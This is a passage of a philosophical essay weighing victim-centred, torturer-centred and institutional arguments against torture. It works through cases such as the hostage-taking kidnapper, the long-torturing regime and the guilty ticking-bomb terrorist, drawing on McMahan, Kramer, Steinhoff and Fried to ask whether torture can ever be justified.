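The objection that torture falls on innocent people applies differently to the hostage. A government that tortures an innocent man has usually made a mistake, and better evidence might reduce such mistakes. The kidnapper never cared whether his hostage was guilty, so better evidence would not stop him. The objection to torturing her can only be that she has done nothing to lose her right not to be tortured, which is a victim-centred reason.

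A rule against all torture forbids a kidnapper from torturing a woman in his cellar. It would forbid this even if he were the last kidnapper alive and an exception for him could not lead to others, so the rule explains little about why his act is wrong. Luban, in *Torture, Power, and Law*, treats torture as a way of using pain to communicate absolute dominance over the victim, which a kidnapper can do as well as a state can. On a torturer-centred account, his wish to dominate her degrades him too.

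### The regime that already tortures

If a regime's police have tortured people for decades, one more act may change their habits very little. A defender of the causal argument can answer that something is always left to corrupt. A new recruit may not yet have hurt anyone, and some judge may still question what the police do. This answer works for most actual regimes, but not for one whose officers are all hardened already.

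A better reply is that torture can keep a society corrupt as well as make it corrupt. Someone who has smoked for thirty years still has a reason to refuse the next cigarette, because his lungs may recover if he stops. The French army and the prisons of New South Wales improved considerably, so institutions can recover too, and each act of torture may delay that recovery.

But one act among thousands delays it very little. This argument therefore has the implausible result that torturing the regime's first victim was a serious wrong and torturing its ten-thousandth was a trivial one, although both suffered the same thing.

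The constitutive form has a problem when it appeals to a society's identity. Sachs says that members of the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid, refused to torture because of the kind of people they were. McMahan points out that white defenders of apartheid could have said just as sincerely that they were not the kind of people who lived as equals with those they thought inferior. If what matters is being faithful to one's own values, a regime that values cruelty has no reason to be ashamed of its cruelty.

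Lukes sees that his own argument may be limited in this way. It depends on the belief that every person is sacred, which he describes as part of the customs of liberal democracies. In a footnote he asks whether other traditions also treat people as inviolable, but says the question is too large to answer there. Even if they all did, the argument would not cover a regime that had abandoned its tradition.

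Someone who defends the constitutive form could drop the appeal to identity and say that a regime is worse the more people it tortures, whatever it believes. That is right, and it solves the problem, but each additional victim makes the regime worse only because that person has been wronged.

### The guilty bomber

The bomber is guilty and tells the truth, and the other bad effects largely disappear if the police keep the torture secret and never repeat it. A rule without exceptions still makes the torture illegal, but this does not show that the police acted wrongly.

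McMahan thinks that the bomber is liable to be tortured and that the police do not wrong him by doing it. Maier argues against the view that a wrongdoer has put himself outside morality. Nobody can leave the moral community when it suits him, and we cannot blame the bomber without treating him as a member of it. This is a good answer to the claim that terrorists have no rights, but it doesn't answer McMahan, who says only that the bomber has lost one right, for one purpose, until he reveals where the bomb is. We may shoot a man who is about to shoot a child, even though he also remains a member of the moral community.

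An opponent might appeal instead to the bomber's helplessness. McMahan thinks it is good that the bomber is defenceless, because he has no right to defend himself, and killing his captors so that the bomb would go off would only add to his crimes. But even when it is good that someone is helpless, his helplessness can make it worse to hurt him. We are glad that a murderer is locked up, but we think his warder has a special duty not to beat him. McMahan would reply that the imprisoned murderer no longer threatens anyone, while the bomber still does. So helplessness is a reason for the police to be especially careful, but it does not show that the bomber keeps his right not to be tortured.

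The comparison with rape is harder for McMahan to answer, since many people think the bomber keeps his right not to be raped. But it will persuade only those who think torture and rape affect the victim in similar ways.

Many actual prisoners are less guilty than the bomber. McMahan describes how their liability could justify only part of the suffering the police cause. Suppose the police can prevent a disaster only by causing 100 units of suffering, and one man is slightly responsible for the danger. His responsibility makes him liable to at most 80 units. If the disaster is bad enough, the police might justify the other 20 as a lesser evil, whether they inflict them on him or on an innocent person.

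Nobody can measure suffering this precisely, but the example makes the victim-centred account more exact. The man has no complaint about the 80 units, but he does about the 20, just as the innocent person would, even if the police were right to go ahead. The account might apply in the same way to the Sydney car thief, who meant to steal a car but not to endanger a child. If the beating was worse than he was liable to, the police wronged him to that extent.

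On Kramer's torturer-centred account, the police act wrongly whatever rights the bomber has lost, so the account seems to avoid the dispute about liability. Officers who caused no pain themselves would also act wrongly on this account. McMahan imagines that the terrorist develops agonising kidney stones and that his captors refuse him a painkiller until he tells them where the bomb is. They would be directing him through his pain as closely as any torturer. But the account works only if it is arrogant to direct a guilty man in this way to save his victims. The obvious reason it might be arrogant is that he has a right not to be treated this way, which again raises the question of whether he has lost that right.

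### Covering every use and forbidding every use

If the bomber does keep his right, and torture therefore wrongs everyone who suffers it, the victim-centred account covers all six cases. It still would not follow that nobody should ever torture.

McMahan imagines a case in which a billion innocent people will be tortured for a year unless someone inflicts equivalent torture on one innocent person for the same time. The one person has lost no right, and torturing him would wrong him terribly, so the objection that torture wrongs its victim clearly applies. McMahan thinks that most people would nevertheless accept torturing him. An argument that covers every use of torture therefore forbids every use only if nothing can outweigh it.

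Some philosophers doubt that a moral reason keeps any force once it is outweighed. Lukes quotes Irfan Khawaja, who holds that whatever is really necessary to protect rights is no evil at all. If so, someone who believes that torture always wrongs its victim must either forbid it always or admit that it sometimes wrongs nobody. Michael Walzer thinks instead that a rule still stands when something overrides it, so that we know we have done wrong even when we have done what was best. Walzer seems right about the innocent person whose year of torture saved a billion others. They would owe him an apology as well as enormous gratitude, and we do not owe an apology to someone who has merely had bad luck.

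An absolutist therefore needs a further premise, and one possibility is that damaging a person on purpose can never be justified. The philosopher Christopher Tollefsen explains in the online journal Public Discourse that he and Patrick Lee understand torture as intentionally damaging someone's bodily or personal integrity, which they regard as intrinsically wrong and therefore absolutely prohibited. On their view, an argument that covers every use of torture must forbid every use. But the premise applies to much more than torture. It would also forbid a police marksman to wound a gunman, unless the marksman aimed only to stop him and the wound was a side effect. People who accept ordinary self-defence need to decide whether they believe that.

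Another possible argument is that each person has infinite worth. *Torture: The Lesser Evil?* (2006), an article in a Belgian philosophy journal, holds that the victim's infinite preciousness shows how terrible torture is in a way that autonomy, democracy and civilisation cannot. This may well express what many people feel. But it does not justify an absolute prohibition by itself, because the people whom the bomb will kill are infinitely precious too. The article's conclusion also needs the claim that we must not violate one person even to prevent someone else from violating many.

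The legal scholar Charles Fried, who holds that torture is absolutely wrong, found a similar problem in his own work. In *Heaven: What Sense Can It Make to Say That Something Is Absolutely Wrong?*, he recalls writing in 1978 that we can imagine extreme cases involving the killing of an innocent person. He calls this particularly disturbing because critics were now asking him about an atomic bomb in Chicago.

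McMahan adds a difficulty about where an absolute prohibition would begin. Twisting someone's arm is hardly torture, and most people think it is sometimes justified. Pain comes in degrees, so there must be some amount that is just enough to make an act torture. McMahan asks why nothing could ever justify that amount when something could justify very slightly less. A defender of a legal ban can answer that a law has to draw the line somewhere, as speed limits do. That answer is much weaker in morality, where nobody has to write the rule down and a slightly worse act is normally only slightly harder to justify.

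Kramer calls the prohibition on torture absolute but allows that a weightier duty may sometimes require torture. Steinhoff objects that this gives strange results in law. If an official who tortures to avert a catastrophe should be punished, as Kramer thinks, then an official who refuses should be punished too, because Kramer counts refusing as the graver wrong. Kramer could answer that courts need not punish every wrong. Still, most absolutists mean a prohibition that people ought never to break.

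Steinhoff prefers threshold deontology, which accepts lesser-evil justifications once the stakes are high enough. According to Fried's review of Steinhoff's book, Steinhoff applies this view to rights in general. Threshold deontologists can agree that torture wrongs everyone who is not liable to it. But they cannot say precisely how high the threshold is, and a government that wants to torture will probably claim to have reached it.

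### One reason or several

A single argument does not have to explain everything that is wrong with torture. Miller himself names two wrongs in the act, extreme suffering and the loss of autonomy, which can occur separately. The climber who loses his arm suffers agony while someone carries out his wishes, and a prisoner given a truth drug might lose control of what he says without any pain. Torture combines the two wrongs, because the torturer takes away his victim's autonomy by making him suffer. Each plausibly makes the act worse.

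Someone might combine larger arguments in the same way and say that torture is wrong because it hurts its victim, degrades the torturer, damages institutions and makes enemies. This approach is useful for persuading people who disagree about philosophy. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, for instance, believes that human dignity makes torture always wrong but, as McMahan notes, does not argue for that. She argues against torture on practical grounds, so a reader who doubts that terrorists have dignity can still accept her conclusion about what governments should do.

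A combined view can also explain why some cases of torture are worse than others. If a kidnapper and a policeman cause the same pain, the policeman's act may be worse because he betrays his office and because his colleagues may have to lie for him. On the victim-centred account alone, the two acts would be equally wrong.

Combining the arguments against torture adds weight only if they are independent. Torture gives judges a reason to ignore injuries, and the harm this does to other defendants is separate from the harm to the prisoner. But a critic might also say that torture wrongs the prisoner, disgraces the torturer who wrongs him, and disgraces the nation that allows it. These claims may all be true, but treating them as three separate reasons counts the same wrong more than once. The dependence argument, that torture corrupts people only because it is already wrong, applies to this kind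 of disgrace and much less to the effect on judges.

The accounts that focus on the victim and on the torturer may be closer still. *Maureen Ramsay on torture*, a blog post, quotes Ramsay's suggestion that the relationship of power and defencelessness may be both what is inherently wrong with torture and why people use it. If she is right, the torturer's arrogance and the victim's degradation are two descriptions of one relationship. It would then be a mistake to count them as separate wrongs, though each description may help us see what the other leaves out.

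Bernstein ties the victim to society differently. He thinks dignity depends on other people's recognition, so a state that gives up the ban on torture damages the standing of all its citizens, including those it never tortures. But a prisoner of a regime that has always tortured would then have less dignity to violate, so the arguments about society and about the victim would both be weakest against such a regime.

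The hardest case for a combined view puts two of the six together. The police torture the guilty bomber only until he tells them the truth, and nobody ever finds out or does it again. The only objections left are that the torture wrongs the bomber and that it disgraces the police and their country. The disgrace seems to depend on the wrong, so if the victim-centred account fails, the torturer-centred account seems to fail too.

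Independent reasons do help in less extreme cases. Suppose police want to beat a man who is probably a thief, to recover stolen medicine that its owner may not need. They may be unsure whether he is liable to be beaten or whether beating him would work. The chance of hurting an innocent man, the lies they would have to tell afterwards and the example to younger officers could together be enough to rule out the beating. When the choice is between one guilty man's pain and the destruction of a city, the same reasons still apply, but they are much too weak to decide the matter.
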